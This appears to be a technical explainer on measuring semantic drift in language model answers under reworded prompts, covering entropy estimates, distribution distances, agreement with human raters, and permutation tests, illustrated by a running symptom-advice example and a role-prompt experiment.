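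They tested it on 60 combinations of model and dataset, and it predicted errors better than the other measures in most comparisons. With Llama 2 70B Chat, the AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.87 on biomedical questions and from 0.77 to 0.84 on trivia. With Falcon 40B, it fell slightly on one dataset, from 0.78 to 0.76. The measure is harder to interpret than semantic entropy, because an evaluator can list the clusters behind a semantic entropy of 0.61, but an eigenvalue doesn't correspond to any particular piece of advice.

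### Too few answers, or the wrong clusters

Estimates of semantic entropy are too low on average when the evaluator samples only a few answers, because rare meanings are often missed. In the symptom example, the true value is 0.61 nats. The frequency-only estimate averages 0.56 with ten answers and 0.40 with three, since all three answers have the same meaning 37% of the time, which makes the estimate zero. The shortfall is larger when there are more meanings. If a question had 20 equally likely meanings, the true entropy would be 3.0 nats, but the frequency-only estimate from ten answers could not exceed 2.3.

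Comparing the spread of answers under two prompts is unfair if the samples differ in size. With twenty answers to the original prompt and five to the reworded one, the model would look more consistent on the second even if the rewording had no effect.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) propose a correction in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They borrow from ecologists, who estimate how many species live in an area from a sample that has missed some of them. The clue is the number of species that appear exactly once, because a sample with many such singletons has probably missed others. If n answers fall into k clusters, and f of the clusters contain a single answer, the estimated number of meanings is

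k n / (n − f).

Suppose ten answers fall into clusters of five, three, one and one. Then k is 4, f is 2, and the estimated number of meanings is 40/8 = 5, so the sample has probably missed one. The correction multiplies each observed frequency by 4/5 to leave some probability for the missed meaning. It then divides each cluster's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a meaning with that frequency would appear at least once in ten answers, which gives rare meanings more weight. The entropy rises from 1.17 to 1.45.

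The formula fails when every answer has its own cluster, because n − f is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore also compute a second estimate from the entailment probabilities and use the larger of the two when both exist.

The correction was tested by estimating semantic entropy from ten answers and comparing the result with the entropy of 100 answers, which was treated as the truth. The correction reduced the mean squared error for all five models on all four datasets. On biomedical questions, many of which had several right answers, the error for Mistral 7B fell from 2.04 to 0.73. On a set of questions where Gemma 3 12B was already fairly consistent, that model's error fell only from 0.09 to 0.06. The correction can also overestimate the entropy. For three questions, a very rare meaning happened to appear among the first ten answers, and the corrected entropy was at least ten times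 too high.

The estimated number of meanings, used on its own, was among the best of eleven methods for flagging wrong answers. It matched kernel language entropy and outperformed semantic entropy.

McCabe and colleagues take the clusters as given, but clustering errors can bias the entropy. It comes out too high when the entailment model fails to recognise paraphrases and splits one meaning into several clusters, and too low when the model merges different meanings.

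*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) clusters the answers using sentence embeddings instead of an entailment model. Its method, K-medoids, picks K of the sampled answers as representatives and assigns every other answer to the nearest one. It tries different values of K, rejects any grouping with a loose cluster, and looks for tight clusters that are far apart. An evaluator can then read each cluster's representative and see how close the other answers in the cluster are to it. Across four models and five sets of questions, the method predicted errors about as well as the entailment version.

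Clustering answers by their embeddings has three drawbacks for measuring drift. The search for the number of clusters starts at two, and the method puts all the answers in one cluster only if their embeddings are practically identical, so ten paraphrases of the same advice would normally count as at least two meanings. The researchers also tuned the thresholds separately for each model and dataset, using questions for which they knew whether the model was right. The entailment version doesn't need these labels, which an evaluator with open-ended questions may not have. Finally, sentence encoders tend to give a piece of advice and its reversal similar embeddings, so the method can miss a reversal, the most serious error when measuring drift.

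### The distance between two prompts

To measure drift, the evaluator needs the same clusters for both prompts. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) get them by pooling in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They had trained a model to add phrases such as "it is unlikely that" to doubtful answers, and wanted to check that the training had not changed the answers themselves. For each question they sampled 20 answers under each of two conditions, had a judge model sort all 40 into clusters, and worked out what share of each set fell into each cluster. They then took the total variation distance between the two sets of shares,

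TV = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|,

where p_k and q_k are the shares of cluster k under the two conditions.

Pooling the answers before clustering avoids having to match clusters from two separate clusterings, which might divide the answers differently. Each answer keeps the label of the condition it came from, unlike in the pooling that Xia and colleagues describe.

Eikema and colleagues compared the trained model with the original. They also compared the original model's answers under two prompts, one of which asked it to express its uncertainty. As a baseline, they measured the distance between two independent samples from the same model and prompt. One version of the training changed the meanings of the answers less than the change of prompt did.

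That baseline is above zero because two samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly. With 20 answers per side and the probabilities from the symptom example, it would average about 0.11. It grows with the number of meanings. If all 40 answers had different meanings, the distance would be 1 even though both sets came from the same distribution.

In the symptom example, the total variation distance is 0.4. The semantic entropy is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.61 nats under both the original prompt and the rewording, because the two meanings have only swapped probabilities. An evaluator who tracked only entropy would report no change, even though the most common advice had reversed.

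Total variation treats every pair of clusters as equally different. If the rewording moved 40% of the answers from "see a doctor today" to "see a doctor today or tomorrow", the distance would be 0.4, just as if they had moved to "wait a few days". An evaluator who has graded scores for the pairs can use them directly, without forming clusters. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) do this in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, which replaces the words of a prompt one at a time with near neighbours to find out which of them the answers depend on. Their measure is the energy distance,

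E = 2A − B − C,

where A is the average distance between an answer to one prompt and an answer to the other, B is the average distance between two answers to the original, and C is the average distance between two answers to the altered prompt. They chose it because it works on pairs and does not require anyone to estimate the full distributions.

A, B and C are rates of disagreement if distance is 1 for answers that differ in meaning and 0 for answers that agree. In the symptom example, E = 2(0.58) − 0.42 − 0.42 = 0.32.

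*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) compares language models using only A, taking one minus the average cosine similarity between ten answers from one model and ten from another. This can make two identical models look different if their answers vary. The table shows the same problem in the symptom example, where the original prompt always gives A with probability 0.7.

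| Probability of A after rewording | Semantic entropy after rewording | Disagreement between prompts (A in the formula) | Total variation | Energy-type distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (no effect) | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

In the last row, the rewording makes the model recommend a doctor every time. Disagreement between the prompts is then lower than when the rewording has no effect, even though the advice has changed for 30% of users.

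Subtracting only the disagreement among the original prompt's answers would not be enough either. If those answers were split evenly between A and B, two of them would disagree half the time. One of them would also disagree with an answer to the rewording half the time, however the rewording's answers were split between A and B, so the difference would always be zero.

With yes-or-no disagreement, the energy-type distance equals the sum of the squared changes in the clusters' probabilities. Small shifts therefore give very small values: a shift of 0.1 between two meanings gives a total variation of 0.1 but an energy-type distance of only 0.02. With graded scores, however, the energy-type distance can account for how similar two meanings are. If "today" and "today or tomorrow" are 0.1 apart instead of 1, moving 40% of the answers from one to the other gives a distance of 0.032 instead of 0.32.

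The choice of distance between embeddings affects which changes the measure can detect. For embeddings of length one, cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance, so the formula reduces to the squared distance between the two average embeddings. A rewording that made the answers more varied without moving their average would score zero. Unsquared straight-line distance can detect such a change. Rauba and colleagues found that cosine and straight-line distances ranked the words of a prompt in a similar order, so the difference may seldom matter in practice. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) also applies an energy test to embedded answers from pairs of reworded questions.

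Rauba and colleagues compute the averages B and C over all n² combinations, including each answer with itself, which is always at distance zero. These zeros bias both averages downward. With ten answers, a disagreement of 0.42 falls to 0.378 on average, so two samples from the same prompt appear 0.084 apart. Leaving out the self-pairs removes the bias, but the measured distance for an unchanged prompt will then sometimes be slightly negative.

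*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) measures the distance between a model's answers and people's answers to the same questions. When comparing answers within each set, it includes pairs of an answer with itself for the human answers, which are a fixed set, but not for the model's answers, which are a sample. It also splits each change in the distance into two parts, one from the model's answers moving closer to or further from the human ones, and one from the model's answers becoming more or less like each other. The same split would help in a drift test, because the total change alone does not show whether a rewording moved the answers or only made them more alike.

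### Reading the probabilities instead of sampling

Two earlier measures of sensitivity to prompts take a different route and use the model's own probabilities.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) start from the idea behind their index, *POSIX*, that if two prompts have the same intent, a model should be about equally likely to give any particular response to either. Take N versions of a prompt, x_1 to x_N, and let y_j be the response to x_j and L_j its length in tokens. The sensitivity for this set of prompts is

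ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) |log( P(y_j | x_i) / P(y_j | x_j) )|,

and POSIX is the average of ψ over all the sets in a test. Each term asks how much the probability of a response changes when another version of the prompt takes the place of the one that produced it.

The index ψ can detect shifts in probability that don't change the most probable answer. For example, if a model words A only as "See a doctor today", which is four tokens, and rewording the prompt lowers A's probability from 0.95 to 0.55, ψ is 0.14.

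Chatterjee and colleagues applied the index to eight open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using 60 versions of each prompt. On multiple-choice questions, changing the template had the largest effect for every model, with scores from 0.81 to 1.67. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing had the largest effect for six of the eight. Training a model to follow instructions did not reliably lower sensitivity, and it raised Llama 2 7B's score for paraphrased open-ended requests from 0.25 to 0.66. Adding even one worked example to the prompt nearly always lowered sensitivity.

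However, the index measures changes in the probability of a wording, which need not be changes in meaning. In Dixon's clinical example, the rewording lowered the probability of "urgent review" from 0.45 to 0.20 and raised that of "immediate escalation" from 0.15 to 0.40. If each phrase is two tokens long and is the response to one of the prompts, ψ is 0.45, although the model describes the case as urgent as often as before. In the symptom example, the advice reverses, but ψ is only 0.21 if each meaning has one four-token wording. Dividing by length explains part of the gap, but without it the two cases would still score about the same, at 0.90 and 0.85.

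Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2023) use probabilities to generate text that brings out the difference between two prompts. Their method, which they present in *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding*, writes a continuation that is likely after a prompt x but unlikely after a contrasting prompt x′. At each step it compares the probability of every token w after the two prompts, with the text so far added to both, and calls the difference Δ(w). It then chooses from the adjusted probabilities

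p̃(w) ∝ exp(λ Δ(w)) p(w | x),

where λ sets the strength of the contrast. At λ = 0, this is ordinary decoding.

In one experiment, models completed a sentence about why a software developer failed a job interview, and only the developer's name changed. With greedy decoding, human raters judged the reason biased in 10% of a T5 model's completions for Egyptian men's names. With a λ of 10, the share was 45%, and one completion mentioned an immigrant's accent. For American men's names, the share was zero in both settings.

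The method can also measure how strongly a perturbation affects the output. Yona and colleagues generate one continuation that favours x over x′ and another that favours x′ over x, and increase λ until the similarity between them falls below a threshold. This value of λ is λ*, and a low λ* means a strong effect. In the symptom example, suppose a single token decides between A and B. If a rewording lowers the probability of A from 0.95 to 0.55, a λ of about 0.25 is enough to change the rewording's continuation to B. If it lowers the probability only to 0.90, λ has to reach about 22.

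But λ* also depends on how close the model was to a tie. A fall from 0.55 to 0.51 is smaller than a fall from 0.95 to 0.90, yet a λ of about 0.5 is enough to make it visible in the generated text. Contrastive decoding is therefore better at finding a difference than at measuring it, and its outputs do not show how often a user would get the biased reply.

Both methods require more access to the model than sampling does. POSIX requires the probability of a response under a prompt that did not produce it. Contrastive decoding requires the probabilities of all candidate next tokens under two prompts at every step, and control over which token comes next. An evaluator can get all of this from an open model, but commercial services do not always return even the probabilities of the text a model has just written, as McCabe and colleagues point out. Clustering answers and computing pairwise distances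 require only the text.

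## Do the automatic scores agree with human readers?

Researchers have mostly tested measures such as semantic entropy by how well they predict a model's errors. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses human comparisons as the ground truth, because two answers have the same meaning if readers take the same thing from both. Correctness seems to be a poor guide to whether answers have the same meaning. In *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) asked volunteers whether a model's answers to reworded questions were equivalent. The volunteers' labels correlated at −0.10 with each of two measures of accuracy.

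Some evaluators, including these researchers, ask raters for a yes or no, while others use a six-point scale. On Wu and colleagues' scale, 5 means that two texts are completely equivalent, 4 that only unimportant details differ, 3 that some important information differs or is missing, and 1 that the texts share only a topic. Michel and colleagues' scale for translations also runs from 0 to 5, but a 4 means that the meaning is essentially equal and some of the phrasing is unnatural. Two studies can therefore report the same average rating for different kinds of answers.

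With either format, a rater must still judge whether a detail such as "or tomorrow if there are no appointments" is important.

### A study with nearly 3,000 raters

Wu and colleagues took 50 questions about short stories from CoQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, and 50 real requests from a collection of chatbot conversations. They assigned each prompt to one of three small open models and sampled ten answers per prompt. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so the 100 prompts produced 4,500 pairs, of which 2,938 were distinct. They recruited 2,976 people in the United States, who rated five pairs each. For every pair, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest.

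They then compared the ratings with four automatic scores. BLEU and ROUGE count shared word sequences. BERTScore matches words between two texts by their contextual embeddings, and USE, the Universal Sentence Encoder, gives each text a single embedding. The table shows Spearman correlations, which are 1 when a score ranks the pairs in the same order as the raters and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

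| Model | Prompts | Mean answer length (tokens) | BERTScore | BLEU | ROUGE | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Stories | 19 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Real requests | 37 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Stories | 19 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Real requests | 46 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | Stories | 49 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
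| Mistral 7B | Real requests | 134 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| All | Both | 53 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Overall, the scores based on word counts did about as well as those based on embeddings. All four did much better on the story questions, except with Mistral.

Short factual answers flatter every score. If the answer to a question is a name, there are few ways to phrase it, so answers that agree usually share their words and answers that disagree usually don't. Two long answers can share most of their words and still differ in the one that matters. This probably explains the exception, since Mistral's answers to the story questions were more than twice as long as the other models'. (Each model had only about 17 story questions, so the choice of questions may also have played a part.)

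Repeated answers make it even easier for the automatic scores to agree with human readers. Only 54% of the pairs from Gemma and Llama were distinct, compared with 89% of those from Mistral, and identical answers get the maximum on any sensible score. Wu and colleagues left identical answers out of the rating task, but they describe the correlations as covering all 4,500 pairs, so these easy cases seem to count towards the results.

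Pooling different prompts can also raise a correlation. Answers to "Where was the first modern Olympic Game?" resemble each other more than answers to an open-ended request do, and almost any score will reflect that difference. Suppose half the pairs came from factual questions, and both the raters and the score ranked all of these as more similar than all the open-ended pairs. Even if the score ordered the pairs at random within each half, its correlation with the raters would be 0.75. The real scores do better than this, as the table shows, but each row still pools many prompts. An evaluator measuring drift needs to know how well a score separates answers to a single question, and the correlation within one question could be much lower.

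### From pairs to whole sets of answers

Wu and colleagues next gave each answer a consistency score, its average similarity to the other nine answers. With USE as the similarity measure, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with human ratings. They also tested semantic entropy and their own ensemble, which combines 16 statistics of the model's logits and token probabilities. The ensemble did as well as USE and better than semantic entropy, BERTScore, BLEU and ROUGE. USE and the ensemble also did best when the researchers averaged the ten answers' scores to get one score per prompt.

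The rating scale may have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage, because semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different, while the raters could give partial credit. The ensemble had an advantage because Wu and colleagues fitted it to the human ratings. They tested it on held-out answers, but they may have fitted it to other answers to the same prompts.

The ensemble scored all 1,000 answers in 0.0044 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for semantic entropy, and it needs only one answer per prompt. But it predicts how much a model's answers to a prompt will vary without comparing them, so it can't show whether the answers to two prompts differ in meaning.

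### Why another study ranked the scores differently

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, found that entailment scores matched human judgements much more closely than word overlap did. Three volunteers labelled 100 pairs of answers to paraphrased questions as consistent or inconsistent. The answers came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The correlation with the volunteers' labels was 0.73 for an entailment model, 0.55 for a paraphrase classifier and 0.26 for ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared sequence of words. The 2022 study found similar correlations for 903 pairs from a smaller model, with 0.70 for entailment, 0.54 for BERTScore, 0.52 for paraphrase and 0.32 for shared words.

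These results don't contradict Wu and colleagues' findings on entailment, because they did not test it on individual pairs. But the correlation for ROUGE was 0.73 in one study and 0.26 in the other, and that difference needs explaining.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the answers were generated. Wu and colleagues sampled one prompt repeatedly, so answers that agreed were likely to use the same words. In the other two studies, each answer came from a different wording of the question, and models often repeat the wording they receive. The questions in those studies were also about popular misconceptions, where a true answer and a false one can be worded alike. In one example from the 2025 paper, a model says that a victim of domestic violence cannot drop the charges, but when the question is reworded, it says the victim can.

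The form of the ratings also affects agreement. A six-point scale gives partial credit for a shared topic or a few shared details, which word overlap detects well, while a yes-or-no label gives none. Yes-or-no labels also limit how high the correlation can go. If half the pairs are equivalent, a score that ranks every equivalent pair above every other pair, with no ties, has a Spearman correlation of only 0.87 with the labels. If a fifth of the pairs are equivalent, the limit is 0.69. The correlation of 0.73 for entailment is therefore closer to the maximum than it would be on a graded scale.

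Raj and colleagues compared answers to different wordings of a prompt, as a drift test usually does, so their results are the more relevant of the two. They favour entailment over word overlap. However, the 2025 study used 100 pairs, so each of its correlations is uncertain by 0.1 or more.

Word overlap also agreed only modestly with human ratings in machine translation. In 2019, Michel and colleagues had two people rate each of 900 pairs of French sentences and 1,200 pairs of English ones, with a third person settling disagreements. They measured agreement with Pearson correlation, which shows how close a relationship is to a straight line. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.42 in French and 0.36 in English. METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms, reached 0.44 and 0.48, and chrF, which compares short sequences of characters, reached 0.59 and 0.50. Among the French pairs whose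 only difference was scrambled letters, chrF's correlation fell to 0.38.

### Automatic clusters and a human's

McCabe and colleagues checked clusters of answers instead of scores for pairs. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 131 questions 100 times each. Every question had several right answers, as "name a continent" does, and one person sorted the responses by meaning. For the questions where this annotator found more than one meaning, clusters based on an entailment model matched the annotator's sorting on 85% of pairs, and clusters based on a language model's output matched it on 84%.

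Clusters based on embeddings matched the annotator on 82% of pairs when two answers counted as neighbours up to a cosine distance of 0.05, but on only 66% when the limit was 0.15. Normalised mutual information, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.71 to 0.27.

These questions needed answers of only a few words, so errors could well be more common on longer answers. There was also only one annotator, so it is unclear how many of the mismatches another person would have judged differently.

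### What the ratings leave open

Human raters make mistakes, even on easy pairs. In a trial with 20 people, Wu and colleagues included a pair of identical answers. Seventeen people gave the pair a 5, and the other three gave it a 4, a 3 and a 0. In the main study, half the participants finished in about five minutes, so they spent at most a minute or so on each pair.

Raters' lack of expertise is a harder problem, because a score that ignores the same changes in meaning as the raters will appear to agree with them very well. Wu and colleagues removed coding questions because participants might not have had the background to rate the answers. The same concern applies to medicine and law. A lay reader may see that one answer recommends 5 mg of a drug and another 50 mg, but mark the difference as unimportant. The reader may also overlook that only one of two answers makes the right to a refund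 depend on giving notice within 14 days.

People also disagree about what counts as nearly the same. Wu and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They calculated it after dropping the highest and lowest ratings, which inflates the figure. The volunteers who gave yes-or-no labels agreed more closely, with values of 0.84 and 0.9 on a similar measure, Fleiss' kappa.

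Some of this disagreement reflects stable differences between people. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), a language model describes how one annotator judges whether two questions are paraphrases. The annotator apparently rejects a pair if one question mentions steak and the other a tomahawk steak. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes such differences in interpretation from a person's inconsistency in applying their own view. Averaging several ratings reduces the effect of inconsistency, but the evaluator still has to decide whose interpretation fits the purpose. This decision is harder for long answers because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, two passages that make many claims may agree only in part.

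### Why a correlation doesn't justify a cut-off

An evaluator often needs a cut-off to decide whether the meaning has changed, such as treating a similarity below 0.8 as a change. A Spearman correlation can't show whether the cut-off is in the right place, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a metric gave every equivalent pair 0.95 and every other pair 0.90, it would separate the two groups perfectly, but a cut-off of 0.8 would classify every pair as equivalent.

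An automatic score can correlate highly with human ratings without being close to them. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), one automatic score had a correlation of 0.67 with people's overall ratings but differed from them by 1.21 points on average. For coherence, the correlation was only 0.36, but the average difference was smaller, at 0.44 points.

Michel and colleagues found that 90% of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78 out of 100. To judge whether 78 is a good cut-off, we also need to know how many pairs with a changed meaning scored above it. If a test contained 100 pairs rated 4 or 5 and 100 pairs with a changed meaning, and half of the changed pairs scored above 78, then 50 of the 140 pairs above the cut-off would be errors. A cut-off that works for one system may also fail for another. McCabe and colleagues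 make this point about an earlier practice of counting an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against a reference answer was above 0.3, since some models are wordier than others.

### Building a local validation set

An evaluator can check a score and its cut-off on labelled pairs of answers from the system under test. The set should include pairs from the original prompt, pairs from the altered prompt, and pairs with one answer from each. Otherwise, the evaluator could mistake scoring errors that are more common under one prompt for drift.

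*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of whether models give in to users who challenge them, balanced its sample in a similar way. Four people labelled 48 responses, eight from each of six experimental conditions, without seeing the judge model's verdicts. On the complete responses, the average agreement between two people was 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that allows for chance, and the judge's agreement with the majority was 0.70. The labels were for correctness, but the comparison is just as useful for equivalence, because a reader who saw only the 0.70 might blame the judge for a level of disagreement that is also found between people.

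A random sample may contain few of the most serious changes, so the evaluator should add some deliberately:

- answers that differ only in a dose, a deadline, a condition or a "not";
- faithful rewrites that share almost no words with the original;
- answers that add or drop a warning;
- near-misses such as "today" and "today or tomorrow".

People who know the subject should label the added cases, following a written rule about which details matter for the intended use. The results should be reported separately, because including them would distort the error rate for ordinary answers. Each type of change needs more than a handful of cases, because even a score that detected all 30 changed doses in a test could miss nearly 10% of such changes in general.

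The evaluator should count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pairs separately. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compared a judge model with one annotator on 200 free-text answers to questions about medical images. In almost all its errors, the judge rejected an answer that the annotator accepted. These rejections lowered measured accuracy by an estimated 2.6 percentage points on one dataset and 4.6 on another. In a drift test, a judge this strict would exaggerate disagreement. If it labelled 10% of matching pairs as different and made no other errors, the 42% and 58% in the symptom example would become 48% and 62%. An evaluator who looked only at the second figure would overstate the effect of the rewording.

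Repeating some of the pairs shows how consistent the raters and the judge are. A consistent judge may still give the same wrong verdict every time, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) recommends checking both its consistency and its agreement with people. The evaluator should also choose the cut-off on one part of the set and measure the errors on the rest, because testing a cut-off on the pairs used to choose it makes it look more accurate than it is.

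The labels will not stay valid indefinitely. In *The Case for LLM Consistency Metrics in Cybersecurity (and Beyond)*, Akgul, one of Wu's co-authors, advises repeating the comparison with human judgements periodically, especially in a new domain or after a major model update.

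## How can the effect of a perturbation be told apart from chance?

Two samples of answers to the same prompt are usually some distance apart. Before attributing a distance to a rewording, an evaluator needs to know what distances would occur if the rewording had no effect. A permutation test estimates this from the answers already collected. It repeatedly reassigns the answers to the two prompts at random and counts how often the resulting distance is at least as large as the original one.

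### Reshuffling the answers

Rauba and colleagues built a test of this kind for language models, which they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. The evaluator samples k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the altered one. The cosine similarity of their embeddings serves as the score for each pair. The evaluator then makes two lists:

- P_0 contains the similarity of every pair of original answers, which makes k(k − 1)/2 numbers.
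- P_1 contains the similarity of every original answer to every answer from the altered prompt, which makes k² numbers.

P_0 shows how much the original answers vary anyway. If the alteration has no effect, P_1 should look much the same. Rauba and colleagues measure the difference between the lists with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JSD(P_0, P_1) = ½ KL(P_0 ‖ M) + ½ KL(P_1 ‖ M),

where M is the average of the two distributions. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between one distribution's probabilities and another's. With logarithms to base 2, the JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Cosine similarities are long decimals that almost never repeat, so the evaluator has to group them into bins first. Otherwise the lists would share no values and the JSD would be 1 whatever the answers said.

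In the symptom example, suppose a perfect yes-or-no operator replaces the cosine. In large samples, 58% of pairs agree in P_0 and 42% in P_1, which gives a JSD of 0.019. This is small for a rewording that reverses the usual advice, and it means little without a comparison with chance.

To make that comparison, the evaluator pools all 2k answers, picks k of them at random to stand in for the original answers, and computes both lists and the JSD again. After B such shuffles, the p-value is

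p = (1 + count) / (1 + B),

where count is the number of shuffles with a JSD at least as large as the real one. If 20 of 999 shuffles reach it, p is 21/1,000, or 0.021. The added 1 stands for the real division, which is one of the possible divisions, and it keeps p from ever being zero. The shuffles need no new answers from the model, which is usually the expensive part.

The test has to shuffle the answers rather than the similarities. If the alteration has no effect, all 2k answers come from one distribution, and every division of them into two groups of k is equally likely. Divisions of the similarities are not equally likely, because each answer contributes to many similarities. For example, one odd original answer lowers k − 1 similarities in P_0 and k in P_1 at once. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) described an earlier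 version of the test that shuffled the similarities, and the later paper corrects this.

Shuffling the similarities as if they were unrelated can greatly underestimate the variation due to chance. Suppose an evaluator draws two sets of 100 answers from the original prompt in the symptom example, which produces 14,950 similarities. By chance alone, the gap between the average agreement in the two lists of similarities has a standard deviation of about 0.027, but shuffling would give an estimate of 0.009. A test at the 5% level based on this shuffling would raise a false alarm about half the time.

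A small p-value means that a difference this large would be rare if the two prompts had the same output distribution. Rauba and colleagues interpret it as a detectable shift in meaning, but that interpretation depends on how well the embedding captures meaning. If a rewording only makes the answers more formal, the output distributions differ and rejecting the null hypothesis is correct, even though the answers give the same advice.

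A large p-value means only that the test found no shift using this similarity score and this number of answers. Rauba and colleagues also compared other models' answers with GPT-4's and found a significant difference for only two, SmolLM and Llama 3.1. The remaining models' answers are unlikely to have had the same distribution of meanings as GPT-4's, and a larger sample would probably have shown more differences.

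### Doctors, comedians and nine models

In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues gave nine models a healthcare question, then put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front of it. Four of the roles were medical (doctor, nurse, medical practitioner and medical supervisor). The others were a comedian, a robot from the future, a child and a reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The researchers expected only the non-medical roles to change the answers. The table shows how many roles made a significant difference (p below 0.05).

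| Model | Medical roles (of 4) | Other roles (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 0 |
| SmolLM 135M | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 0 |
| MagicPrompt | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 of 36 | 11 of 36 |

Rauba and colleagues conclude that the two large models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, behave as expected and that the smaller ones are less robust. The table fits their conclusion about the large models, for which medical roles made a significant difference in none of eight cases and other roles in five of eight. Their conclusion about the smaller models is less clear, because Llama 3.1 8B has the same pattern as GPT-3.5, while Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt did not respond detectably to any role. Across the seven smaller models, medical roles made a significant difference in 7 of 28 cases and other roles in 6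 of 28.

The effect sizes are hard to interpret on their own. The non-significant ones range from 0.12 to 0.28, and many are near 0.2. The child role's effect size of 0.27 for GPT-4 was not significant, but the nurse role's 0.24 for Gemma was. The JSD cannot be negative, so noise can only push it above zero, and how far depends on the number of answers and how much they vary. An evaluator can make an effect size easier to interpret by also reporting the average JSD over the shuffles. An effect size of 0.24 is slightly above the chance average if the shuffles average 0.20, but far above it if they average 0.05.

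The number of tests matters too. Nine models and eight roles make 72 tests, and at the 5% level these would produce about 3.6 false alarms on average if no role had any effect. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 98%. The experiment produced 18 significant results, so some of the effects are probably real, but the count doesn't show which. If all eight tests on a model use the same sample of original answers, an unusual sample can also produce false alarms for several roles at once.

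The Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues recommend for multiple tests, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For the 72 tests here, the threshold is 0.05/72, or about 0.0007. Only the comedian role with GPT-4 and with Llama 3.1 8B might pass, with p-values below 0.001. The evaluator also needs at least 1,439 shuffles, because with B shuffles p can't be lower than 1/(1 + B). The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, rather than the chance of having any.

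The results also depend on the embedding model. The main experiment used OpenAI's ada-002, and Rauba and colleagues repeated it with three others, apparently on GPT-3.5's answers. None of the four medical roles made a significant difference with ada-002, but all four did with each of the other models, even though the effect sizes were smaller (0.02 to 0.09, compared with 0.17 to 0.21 for ada-002). The evidence that GPT-3.5 is stable under medical roles therefore comes from only one embedding model. The other three may have detected slight but real changes, such as a nurse's more reassuring tone. The child role had the largest effect with all four embedding models.

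Changing the distance measure had a similar effect. In another comparison, two of the eight roles were significant with JSD, while all eight were significant with energy distance. The energy distance was 0.01 for the doctor role and 0.14 for the child role, yet both had p-values below 0.001. Someone who saw only the p-values would think the two roles mattered equally.

Which roles had a significant effect also depended on prompt length. Rauba and colleagues lengthened the prompt in steps from 100 to 900 tokens. At 600 tokens, three of the four medical roles had a significant effect, but the comedian and the robot did not. At 800 and 900 tokens, no role did, so a result from a single prompt is weak evidence that a model is stable.

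### When the original answers are evenly split

Comparing P_0 with P_1 can miss a large shift completely. Let p be the probability of A under the original prompt and q its probability under the altered one. Two original answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and an original answer agrees with an answer to the altered prompt with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The second minus the first is

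(2p − 1)(q − p).

The shift q − p is multiplied by 2p − 1, so the product is zero when the original answers are evenly split. The table shows three shifts of the same size.

| Probability of A before and after | Agreement within the original answers | Agreement across prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.55 | 0.905 | 0.545 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 → 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

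In the last row, agreement across prompts would stay at 50% even if the altered prompt always gave A. Collecting more answers doesn't help. The same thing happens with any number of equally likely meanings.

Swapping the prompts changes the result. In the last row, if the evaluator treats the prompt that gives A with probability 0.1 as the original, agreement is 0.82 within that prompt's answers and 0.50 across prompts, so the shift becomes easy to detect. A test of whether two prompts have the same output distribution should not depend on which one is treated as the original.

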